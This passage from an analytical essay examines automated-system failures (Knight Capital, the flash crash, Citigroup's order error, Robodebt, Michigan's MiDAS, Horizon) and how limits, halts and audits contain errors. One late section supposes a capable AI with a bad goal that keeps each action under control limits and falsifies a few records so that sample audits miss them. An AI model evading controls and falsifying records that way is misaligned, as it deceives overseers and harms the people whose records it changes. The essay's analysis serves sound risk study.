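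Knight probably could not have measured its losses as they happened, although the table assumes it could. A program that keeps buying a stock pushes the price up, which makes the shares it bought earlier look profitable. If it buys 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.10 and 100 at $10.20, it has paid $3,030 for shares that are worth $3,060 at the latest price. When the price falls back to $10, the $30 paper gain becomes a $30 loss. Popper similarly attributes Knight's losses to having to sell overvalued shares back into the market.

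Nanex, a market data firm, suggested another way the program could have lost money. International Business Times reports its theory that the program kept buying at the price sellers were asking and immediately selling at the lower price buyers were offering, about 40 times a second in shares of the power company Exelon. Such losses would have shown up at once. Nanex inferred its theory from trading data before the cause of the failure was known, and the SEC doesn't divide the loss between the two causes.

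A limit on the size of the position avoids this problem. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, counting purchases and short sales together, but Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The position reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, more than 3,000 times the limit, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop would have taken effect in less than a second, or in less than a minute even if the position had grown slowly at first.

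A $2 million limit would probably be too strict for a whole firm of Knight's size and often interrupt ordinary business. A $200 million limit on unmatched trades would still have stopped the router after somewhere between 80 seconds and eight minutes. Knight would then have held about 3% of its final position and, if losses grew in proportion, lost about $14 million.

### Ordinary orders in absurd quantities

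Power Peg could cause large losses without forecasting prices or following a trading strategy, because Knight let the router send orders in Knight's name without anyone approving them. The exchanges accepted any properly formatted order from Knight, and each trade was binding once an exchange had matched the order with someone on the other side.

Most of the safeguards checked the price of an order or a trade. Knight's router had a cap that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the order arrived. The cap didn't apply to orders like the 212, which customers had sent before the market opened, for the day's first auction. Even if it had applied, it would have missed much of the damage, because many prices moved too little to reach it. The SEC counts 75 stocks in which Knight did more than 20% of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. The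 price moved by more than 10% in only 37 of them.

The exchange also used price to decide which mistaken trades to cancel. According to the notice quoted by NPR (2012), it cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. Almost all of the 4 million trades therefore stood. Individually, most of them looked ordinary. They were mistakes because the customers already had their shares, which a check could detect only by comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. This comparison takes no more intelligence than counting, but Knight had no such check.

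Knight's router had no general reasoning, but it was very good at quickly finding someone to trade with. This speed made the failure worse, since a slower router would have bought fewer unwanted shares, and a program with no abilities at all could not have lost the same amount. The formula for harm treats greater ability as a way to reduce the error rate e, but speed is an ability that increases N, the number of decisions carried out.

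### Who paid

Knight asked the SEC to let it cancel more of the mistaken trades. The agency refused, Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports, and Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, complained that "by any definition this was an error". But the other party to each trade had usually done nothing wrong, and cancelling the trade could have shifted part of Knight's loss to them. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

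Knight sold its unwanted position at once and estimated the loss at $440 million the next day. It later reported $457.6 million in trading losses. Fox Business' *Trading Glitch Fuels 3Q Loss of $390M at Knight Capital* gives a total cost of $461.1 million, which is consistent with the SEC's figure.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The share price fell 32% on the day of the failure and another 63% the day after. On 6 August, a group of financial firms rescued Knight with $400 million in return for preferred stock that they could convert into ordinary shares at about $1.50 each. Full conversion would give them about 73% of the company, according to Knight's filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). One of the rescuers, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight in July 2013. That October, Knight agreed to pay a $12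 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, for breaking the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated trading.

Knight said that its clients had not been harmed. That may be true of the customers whose orders set off the failure, but other investors traded at distorted prices that morning, which helped some and hurt others. Much of the $460 million was therefore a transfer from Knight to whoever sold it shares at inflated prices or bought shares from it at low ones.

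Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that the stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved in price by about 4% and took a day to return to normal, but that trading costs for large institutions stayed higher for more than a week. The market as a whole hardly reacted, and the Dow Jones index was slightly up at lunchtime.

Unlike the agencies behind Robodebt and the Dutch benefit debts, Knight stood to lose its own money from a mistake, so it had a strong reason to prevent one. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning, costing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but didn't examine whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

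## How formal rules also prevent and undo damage

A loss limit that could have stopped Knight's router within minutes is a formal rule, and it needs formal records to work. A program can total a broker's trades every second only because each trade is recorded with a price, a quantity and an owner. A village meeting that settles boundaries by discussion has no such total to watch. If it decides badly for years, nobody can look up which families lost land and compensate them all at once.

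Explicit rules and records help errors spread, but they also let an institution limit errors, halt them and reverse them in bulk. This is the best objection to the idea that formalization makes weak systems dangerous. Stock markets are a good place to test it, because regulators have added many such controls and published accounts of how the controls failed.

### Limits before an order leaves the broker

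The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the market access rule that Knight later broke, requires brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes, before they reach an exchange. To show why the check has to come first, the SEC imagined a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

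The rule stopped some brokers from letting customers trade in the broker's name without any such check. But the rule had applied for more than a year when Knight's router failed, and Knight still hadn't connected its position limit to the router.

*Market Access Rule*, by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists other common faults. Some brokers set limits too high for their business, or raise them temporarily without making sure they return to the old level. Others exempt certain types of order, much as Knight's price cap skipped orders that customers had sent before the market opened. People who find a limit inconvenient may also be able to change it. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) against Citigroup's London trading firm found that traders had changed one maximum-value limit 985 times in about 14 months without the approval the firm's policy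 required.

### Pauses for one share or the whole market

Since 2013, US exchanges have also used price bands, which stop anyone from trading a share too far from its recent price. In an example from the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint scheme for these bands, a share that closed at $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, and the orders at that price don't clear within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. The SEC says the bands are wider for cheaper shares, but even a wide one would have kept Accenture's shares from falling to one cent in the flash crash.

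On 24 August 2015, one market safeguard seems to have set off another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* recounts that protections against a sell-off delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Funds that held those shares were already trading, and their prices dropped while investors couldn't see what the holdings were worth. Price bands, the second safeguard, paused trading 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 times in exchange-traded funds and similar products. The delays can't explain everything, though, because the price of a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though all of those shares had opened on time.

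Trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the end of the day, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
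| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concludes that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time. The weak point was the link to the futures market, where the flash crash had begun. Staff at the Chicago exchange heard about the halts on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded during the delays.

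The working group consisted of representatives from the exchanges and FINRA, advised by large trading firms, so it was judging its own members' rules. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reports more mixed results. Prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and more buyers came forward for the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts help stabilize the market.

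Neither study provides much evidence about runaway programs, because prices fell in March 2020 in response to a real problem, the pandemic. A 15-minute halt gave people time to think but couldn't remove the cause of the fall. The five-second pause in the flash crash is more relevant evidence on feedback loops, though its effect is still disputed.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade after it goes through. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the flash crash, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, and did not make clear how they had chosen that threshold. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price therefore got no relief.

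The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) replaced much of this discretion with fixed thresholds. If an event affects 20 or more stocks, exchanges cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. If it affects between five and 19, the threshold is 10%. The exchanges review these events on their own initiative, so people who lost money don't have to ask, and they normally have to act within 30 minutes of finding the problem.

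Knight wrote to the SEC in 2010 to argue for broad principles instead of numerical thresholds for cancelling trades. Two years later, the 30% threshold left almost all of Knight's 4 million mistaken trades standing. The argument for a fixed number is that other traders can rely on it. Someone who buys a share at 20% below its usual price and sells it a minute later would face a loss if the exchange cancelled only the first trade.

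A failure at the New York Stock Exchange in January 2023 shows how well cancellation can work. Staff had left the backup trading system running alongside the main one. As a result, the main system treated the opening auctions for 2,824 stocks as already finished, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined 9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026). The exchange took 39 minutes to notice the mistake. It then decided to cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks and processed most of the cancellations the same day, Markets Media reports. It could do this quickly because it had a record of every trade, including the price, time and both parties.

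In June 2024, the same kind of rule protected one group of investors and blocked a remedy for another. A fault in the price bands, possibly due to new software, let people buy Berkshire Hathaway shares far too cheaply. The exchange cancelled all trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). When trading resumed after a halt, the price rose above $741,000 before closing at $631,110, and some small investors bought at the peak. Their broker, Interactive Brokers (2024), asked the exchanges to cancel those trades too. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to review them because the prices had been inside the official bands. Interactive Brokers had an interest in the outcome, but the weakness it complained about is real. If every price inside the band counts as valid under the rule, nobody may correct a bad trade there, however obvious the mistake.

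### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader had created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened to the order.

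| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits on individual shares | $248 billion |
| Blocked because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

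More than 99% of the mistaken order never traded. Even so, the firm sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The blocks applied to each stock's order separately, stopping any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They caught 58 of the 349 orders. The other 291 passed, though they averaged about $670 million each, more than ten times the whole intended sale. No block applied to the total. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, which would have stopped the entire order. London added the same limit 11 days after the mistake. A $4 billion limit still allows a total 69 times as large as the intended sale, so smaller mistakes of this kind could still pass.

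Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since. A 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders.

The algorithm also limited the damage. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, based on how many shares usually traded at each hour. Its own sales therefore couldn't make it sell faster, as they could for the flash crash program, which set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume.

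The last control was an emergency stop, which cancels a program's remaining orders. A person usually has to trigger it, so it works only as fast as someone can notice the problem, identify the right program and get the command to work. The trader saw something wrong at 9:07 and, after several attempts, canceled the order at 9:10:30. If sales ran at an even pace, the program sold about $350 million more in those three and a half minutes. An emergency stop also can't reverse sales the program has already made.

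### What people did with the warnings

Laws on automated decisions often rely on a person to review the result. At Citigroup, several people had the chance to do that.

The trader's screen showed one pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader was able to override most of them with a single click and did so. A warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, but it read only that the system couldn't find the value, because a data feed was missing. The same missing feed made another field show 58 million, the number the trader expected to see. A final box showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

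The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts in six seconds, each about an order of more than $25 million, and did not pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

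The trader caught the mistake on a separate risk screen while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade. The trader expected the screen to show a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, but it showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, which was growing quickly. This check succeeded where 711 warnings had failed because the trader compared one number with a definite expectation, and that number didn't depend on the faulty field.

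Human reviewers can also bypass a control that has worked. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in 2018 a client of the same firm wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. An employee saw the alert for the purchase, split the order in two and resubmitted the first part. No one noticed the alert for the sale until the auction was over, because the monitoring system listed alerts one by one and didn't link the pair. By then the firm had bought 2 million shares with no price limit, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

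These cases show how review fails but not how often, because regulators investigate when a trader clicks through a warning, but nobody publishes a notice when a trader reads one and cancels the order. The cases do suggest that adding a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer sees hundreds of alerts, has no independent figure to compare them with, and can dismiss them without giving a reason. FINRA recommends that staff who release a flagged order follow written steps and record their reasons, and that a supervisor then check those reasons.

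### Checks and refunds in public offices

A benefit office can use the same kinds of control. Because a formal decision applies a stated rule to recorded facts, a claimant or a court can repeat the calculation and find the step that went wrong. Informal judgment is harder to check. The Dutch student whose grant was smaller because an official thought she could sew would have had trouble proving that this was the reason.

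Records also let an auditor check a large system with a small sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the office made 20,000 decisions or 20 million. With 50 offices of clerks, each with its own habits, the auditor would need 300 files from every office, or 15,000 in all, to be equally sure about each one. Once an auditor finds a shared error, the office can search its records for every case the error affected, which is how Australia could refund most of the Robodebt money within about 16 months of conceding the error.

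Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that digital systems can make an office easier to hold to account, but don't necessarily keep the records this requires or protect them from later changes. In their view, whether anyone ends up responsible for a decision depends on how people design the system and the office around it. Their argument is theoretical, but the case of the Dutch benefits office supports it. The office's files were good enough for researchers to count missing reminders years later, but the office could no longer reconstruct why its model had selected each person.

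The auditor also has to be independent and check the right thing. An official misled the Ombudsman who examined Robodebt, and an auditor who examined the Dutch benefits office before the courts changed their position would have approved most of its harshest decisions.

Correction was slowest where the people harmed had to start it. A mistaken trade usually hurts a firm that sees the loss the same day and has lawyers, and in large events the exchange acts without waiting for a complaint. A benefit claimant has to notice the error, understand it, find old payslips and risk months of dispute over a few thousand dollars. If, for example, 10% of people with wrong decisions object and two-thirds of them win, individual appeals correct less than 7% of the errors, even though the appeal body is doing its job well.

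When many decisions share an error, a small number of appeals should be enough to expose it. Suppose each appeal has a 10% chance of exposing the faulty rule, independently of the others. After 50 appeals, the chance that at least one has exposed it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But exposing the rule doesn't correct the other decisions if, as with Robodebt, the government applies each ruling only to the person who appealed. If the law had required the government either to challenge the first ruling against income averaging or to apply it to every similar case, a single appeal could have made hundreds of thousands of others unnecessary.

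Some features of formalization therefore raise the correction rate, and others only raise the number of decisions. Standard forms, shared databases and automatic notices let an office decide more cases, but they don't help anyone find a mistake. Warnings that staff can dismiss with one click add little. The correction rate rises when a limit applies to the total and the people or programs it restrains can't override it. It also rises when records are complete enough to reverse each decision, and when the institution has to look for errors itself and apply each finding to all similar cases.

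Error correction has to improve a great deal to make up for higher volume. In the hypothetical office described at the start, clerks decided 20,000 cases and 80% of their errors were corrected, which left 20% standing. If an equally accurate program decides 50 times as many cases, the share left standing must be 50 times smaller, or 0.4%, to keep total harm from rising. That requires a correction rate of 99.6%. Citigroup's controls and the trader's cancellation together stopped about 99.7% of the mistaken order by value, mostly because the blocks and suspensions took effect before the shares were sold. An office that waits for people to object after it has taken their money is unlikely to come close to that rate.

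## How large the harms were and how much the machines caused

Robodebt, the Dutch benefit debts, the flash crash and Knight's trading failure did different kinds of damage, so they are hard to rank by size. The last row of the table is a rough estimate of what would have happened if people had done the work by hand under the same rules.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
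|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system could do | Match records and divide annual incomes | Score applications for checking | Sell a fixed share of recent volume | Split orders and send them to exchanges |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 44,000 compensated, perhaps 20,000 of them by mistake | Unknown | Knight's shareholders and other investors that morning |
| Money | A$1.76 billion claimed, A$751 million collected | At least €1.3 billion in compensation | $99–230 million for the big seller, unknown for others | $460 million |
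| Duration | Over four years | Over six years for the model, longer for the penalty rule | Under 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Reversibility | Most money refunded, illness and deaths permanent | Money partly repaid, lost homes and marriages mostly not | Prices recovered, most bad trades stood | Almost all trades stood |
| Who bore the loss | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | Parents, then taxpayers | People who sold near the bottom | Knight's shareholders |
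| Without the automation | 15–75% as many debts | Nearly the same harm | Probably a slower, smaller fall | Almost no loss |

The Dutch total assumes that all 44,000 people received at least €30,000, the minimum reported for the disputed payments.

### Paper losses and lasting losses

US shares were worth well over $10 trillion in 2010, so a 5% fall took more than $500 billion off their value. Most of it came back within half an hour. Someone who owned Accenture shares and did not trade that afternoon lost almost nothing, although the shares briefly traded at one cent. But an owner whose stop-loss order sold at $20, and who then bought the shares back at $39.51, would have lost $19.51 a share, and whoever bought at $20 would have gained about as much. The exchanges would not have canceled the $20 trade because the price was not low enough. The lasting damage consists of losses like this one,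 and the only good estimate covers a single trader, the fund company whose program sold too cheaply.

Knight permanently lost $460 million. Its share price fell by about 75% in two days, mainly because of that loss, so adding the fall in market value to the $460 million would count the same loss twice.

The A$2.4 billion that Robodebt is said to have cost the government appears to include about A$1 billion in debts that it had never collected. The total appears to be the A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts plus the two settlements, which is how Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, reaches a similar figure. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, and the refunds only returned money that the government had taken.

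### Harm that money doesn't measure

These totals leave out some of the worst harm. Garbutt-Young writes that Robodebt drove some people to go without food or take their own lives. Dutch families lost their homes or broke up. Compensation puts a monetary value on some of this harm, but the amount depends on what the parties agreed to and how much evidence each person can produce.

Deaths caused by Robodebt are especially hard to count. Australia's suicide rate is about 12 per 100,000 people a year, so we would expect more than 200 suicides among 433,000 people over four years even without Robodebt. Letters and relatives' accounts can link a particular death to a debt, but to estimate the total, researchers would have to compare people who received a debt with similar people on benefits who did not.

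### The scale used in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of these frameworks and found that they often describe the size of harms with words such as "severe", without any measurable condition.

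OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, both give numbers. For comparison, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-point scale of harm.

| Document | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
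| Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk (includes) | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

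None of the four cases caused financial losses close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, though the flash crash would meet it if one counted the temporary fall in share prices. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Robodebt would have had to cost more than 80 times as much to meet the threshold, and Knight's failure more than 400 times as much. On the experts' scale, however, Robodebt, the Dutch debts and Knight's loss were all severe. OpenAI writes that it set its threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety measures also cover smaller harms.

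The result is less clear for injuries. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether "grave injury" includes psychiatric illness. If it does, Robodebt quite possibly reached 2,000 grave injuries, since that would require fewer than one in 200 recipients to have become seriously ill. The second settlement compensates people for psychiatric illness, so its individual assessments may eventually give a better idea of how many became seriously ill.

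A benefits scheme can reach the lower threshold of $1 billion. Robodebt probably did, but only if four years of decisions under one rule count as a single incident.

To get the closest tracking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a danger must be "net new" as well as large enough. "Net new" means that nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. All four cases happened before 2021 with ordinary software, so they would fail this test whatever their size. The definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level.

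### What would have happened without the software

The percentages of harm caused by the machine and the institution can add up to more than 100%, because each was necessary for most of the harm. Robodebt would have raised none of its debts based on averages without income averaging, and would probably have raised far fewer debts without software. It is therefore more useful to ask how much harm would have remained if officials had applied the same rule by hand.

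How much of Robodebt's harm the automation caused depends on how many officials the government would have paid for without it. In four years and four months, officials would have checked about 87,000 discrepancies at the old pace of 20,000 a year, or 433,000 at the interim process's pace of 100,000 a year. If a quarter of those checks had found no debt, as in 2009–10, officials would have raised about 65,000 or 325,000 debts. That is 15% or 75% of the actual number of people affected, counting each debt as one person. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because the department had left most discrepancies unchecked for years to save money.

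The machine's contribution is much easier to see in Knight's case. A clerk who needed ten seconds for each order could have sent 270 in 45 minutes, while Knight's router made more than 4 million trades. The Dutch risk model, by contrast, contributed little to the harm. A crude sorting rule led officials to just as many victims as the model did, and the ruinous penalties came from the law as courts then interpreted it.

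The flash crash falls somewhere in between. The fund company had earlier made a sale of the same size, more slowly but also with some automation, and it caused no crash. This suggests the program's design mattered more than automation itself, although the market may also have been calmer during the earlier sale.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

No one has published Robodebt's error rates with and without officials, but figures close to these exist for the US state of Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process. MiDAS compared employers' records with claimants' and flagged possible fraud. It sent questions to an online mailbox that many people had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. They then received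 a letter saying they had committed fraud. If they didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had decided on its own and 44% of the 22,589 that MiDAS had referred to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

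People still cite a higher figure of 93%, for example in an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The Associated Press (2017) reported that figure early in the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

The rate of wrong findings was half as high when an investigator was involved. At that rate, MiDAS would have made about 16,500 fewer mistakes. But the investigators may have received stronger cases, since nothing suggests that the program chose cases for referral at random. It is also uncertain which cases belonged in each group. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, over 5,000 more than in its final count that August.

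People could still owe money after the agency reversed their fraud findings. Most of them had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to cheat. MiDAS could calculate an overpayment from the records, but the records contained little evidence of intent.

Most of the mistakes that got past the investigators came from a single rule, which spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual incomes. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 6,872. The original finding had used the rule in 72% of those reversals. Without these cases, the agency would have reversed only about 13% of the findings.

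Human decisions still went wrong after the agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases by itself. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard. That figure covers every type of decision, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it isn't comparable with the 85%.

Appeals corrected little while MiDAS was in use, resolving only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. A separate $20 million settlement came almost nine years after people began to lose money.

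### From faulty accounts to convictions

In Michigan, a program could produce a penalty without anyone looking at the case. The UK's Horizon scandal caused worse harm to many people, even though the software never imposed a punishment. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches from 1999. Some employees of the company that built it, now called Fujitsu, knew before the launch that faults in the system could create losses that existed only in the accounts.

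According to the official public inquiry (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), the Post Office held postmasters, who ran branches under contract, liable for shortfalls that Horizon showed and insisted that the data was reliable. It suspended thousands of postmasters and prosecuted many of them. In England and Wales, it brought these prosecutions without going through a public prosecutor.

Accused postmasters often faced charges of both theft and false accounting. A conviction for theft would probably have meant prison, while those who pleaded guilty to false accounting could hope for a suspended sentence or unpaid work. An innocent person therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty, and after a guilty plea the court did not have to test whether the money was really missing. The Post Office could then seek repayment of the imaginary loss, which drove some people into bankruptcy.

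The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted on evidence from Horizon. It has evidence of another 50 to 60 who were prosecuted but not convicted, so only about one prosecution in 20 failed. Some shortfalls were real, so we can't assume every conviction was wrong, but the inquiry found that many hundreds were.

Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair could not establish the cause of each death but thought a link was a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

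The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million, an average of about £125,000 each. The average Robodebt claim was roughly A$4,100. Horizon harmed far fewer people than Robodebt, but often much more severely, because investigators, prosecutors and courts treated its incorrect figures as evidence of crime, which left people with criminal records.

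The software's faults caused the false losses. But postmasters had complained about these losses almost from the start, and senior Post Office employees knew or should have known that false losses were possible. If the Post Office had investigated the complaints honestly, the faults would have led to accounting corrections and far fewer convictions.

### Cases known because they went wrong

All these systems are well known because they did great damage. They can't show how often formal systems fail, because the successful ones are left out. Computers already made most decisions on Dutch child benefit in 2014, for example, and that scheme has attracted far less attention than the childcare benefit.

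Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts the explanation. Anyone who studies only very harmful cases will tend to find some mix of large caseloads, frequent errors, heavy losses and few corrections, whatever formalization normally does. The low correction rates in Robodebt, Michigan and Horizon are therefore poor evidence that automated offices usually correct few mistakes.

Failures that share a fault are also easier to discover than unrelated ones, which makes formal systems look worse than informal ones. Hundreds of thousands of debts with the same fault can support a class action, while as many unrelated mistakes by clerks may never form a pattern that a journalist or court would notice. But mistakes in formal systems can also stay hidden for decades. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that the UK has only now announced an investigation into software that the Post Office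 used before Horizon.

For a fair comparison, researchers would need to list every scheme of one kind, such as all programmes for recovering overpaid benefits in several countries, before knowing which had gone wrong. They could then take a random sample of decisions from automated and manual schemes and ask independent reviewers to decide them again from the original evidence, without telling them whether a person or a program decided first. They would also have to follow what happened to people afterwards, since error rates don't measure consequences such as losing a home. And they would have to record the cases that a manual office never opens, because automation may do most of its damage in those cases.

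An agency could run part of this test itself. Suppose Michigan had taken 100 flagged cases, sent a random half to investigators and let MiDAS decide the rest. If the true error rates had been 85% and 44%, a careful review of those 100 cases would have had a more than 99% chance of detecting the difference.

Disasters are harder to study because they are rare. If 3% of schemes end in disaster, researchers who follow 100 of them still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. Finding no disasters in 100 schemes is therefore compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate a government that runs hundreds of schemes could expect several disasters.

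### Why errors are weak evidence about deliberate harm

Apart from Sarao's fake orders in the E-mini market, the damage in these cases came from errors. Errors don't adapt to controls, so a position limit can stop a faulty router, and a small random sample of files can expose a bad rule.

A capable system with a bad goal could behave differently, keeping each order below the limit and falsifying only a few records. If one file in 10,000 were false, a check of 300 random files would have only a 3% chance of including one. The system could also choose its targets, whereas Robodebt's errors, which overcharged some people and missed real debts owed by others, served no purpose. Such a system might therefore do more harm with the same permissions than occurred in these cases.

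The cases are also weak evidence that such a system would succeed. They do show that agencies, exchanges and courts may act on a false record without checking it, which a forger could exploit. But a forger would have to gain access, decide which records to change and avoid being noticed. The faulty programs didn't have to do any of this, because their owners had installed them and given them permission to act.

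## What changes when general-purpose AI works inside formal institutions

Institutions now also give permissions to general-purpose AI, mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can do many tasks described in ordinary language. They can read a payslip or answer a customer's letter, which Robodebt's software and Knight's router could not. Because these models are much more capable than the earlier programs, they should make fewer mistakes on a given task, but institutions can also give them far more to do.

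### Tasks that no longer need tidy records

Bovens and Zouridis found that automating one step of a process forced an office to standardize the steps before it. This held automation back, because a program could decide a case only after somebody had turned it into categories and figures. A language model can take a letter, a contract or a doctor's notes as written and return a category. The institution no longer has to formalize the case first, but it still needs a formal output, such as a yes or no that the next system can act on.

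In March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care for veterans, tried using AI to identify contracts it could do without. ProPublica, a news organization that obtained the code, reports that the software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote the tool for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Agencies had 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government, finished a first version on his second day. The tool gave an older OpenAI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and prompted it to judge whether the VA could do without that contract. More than 2,000 were labelled "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them.

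The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It generated these estimates even though public databases already contained the correct values. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure repeated for all of these contracts.

ProPublica found that it also marked an internet service contract for cancellation, because Lavingia had told it to cancel anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". Experts blamed the outdated models for some of the mistakes. But Lavingia's instructions left out how the VA works and which contracts the law requires, and the first pages of a contract contain little more than a summary. As with Robodebt's annual incomes, a better model could not have worked out facts it never received, although it might have detected that they were missing.

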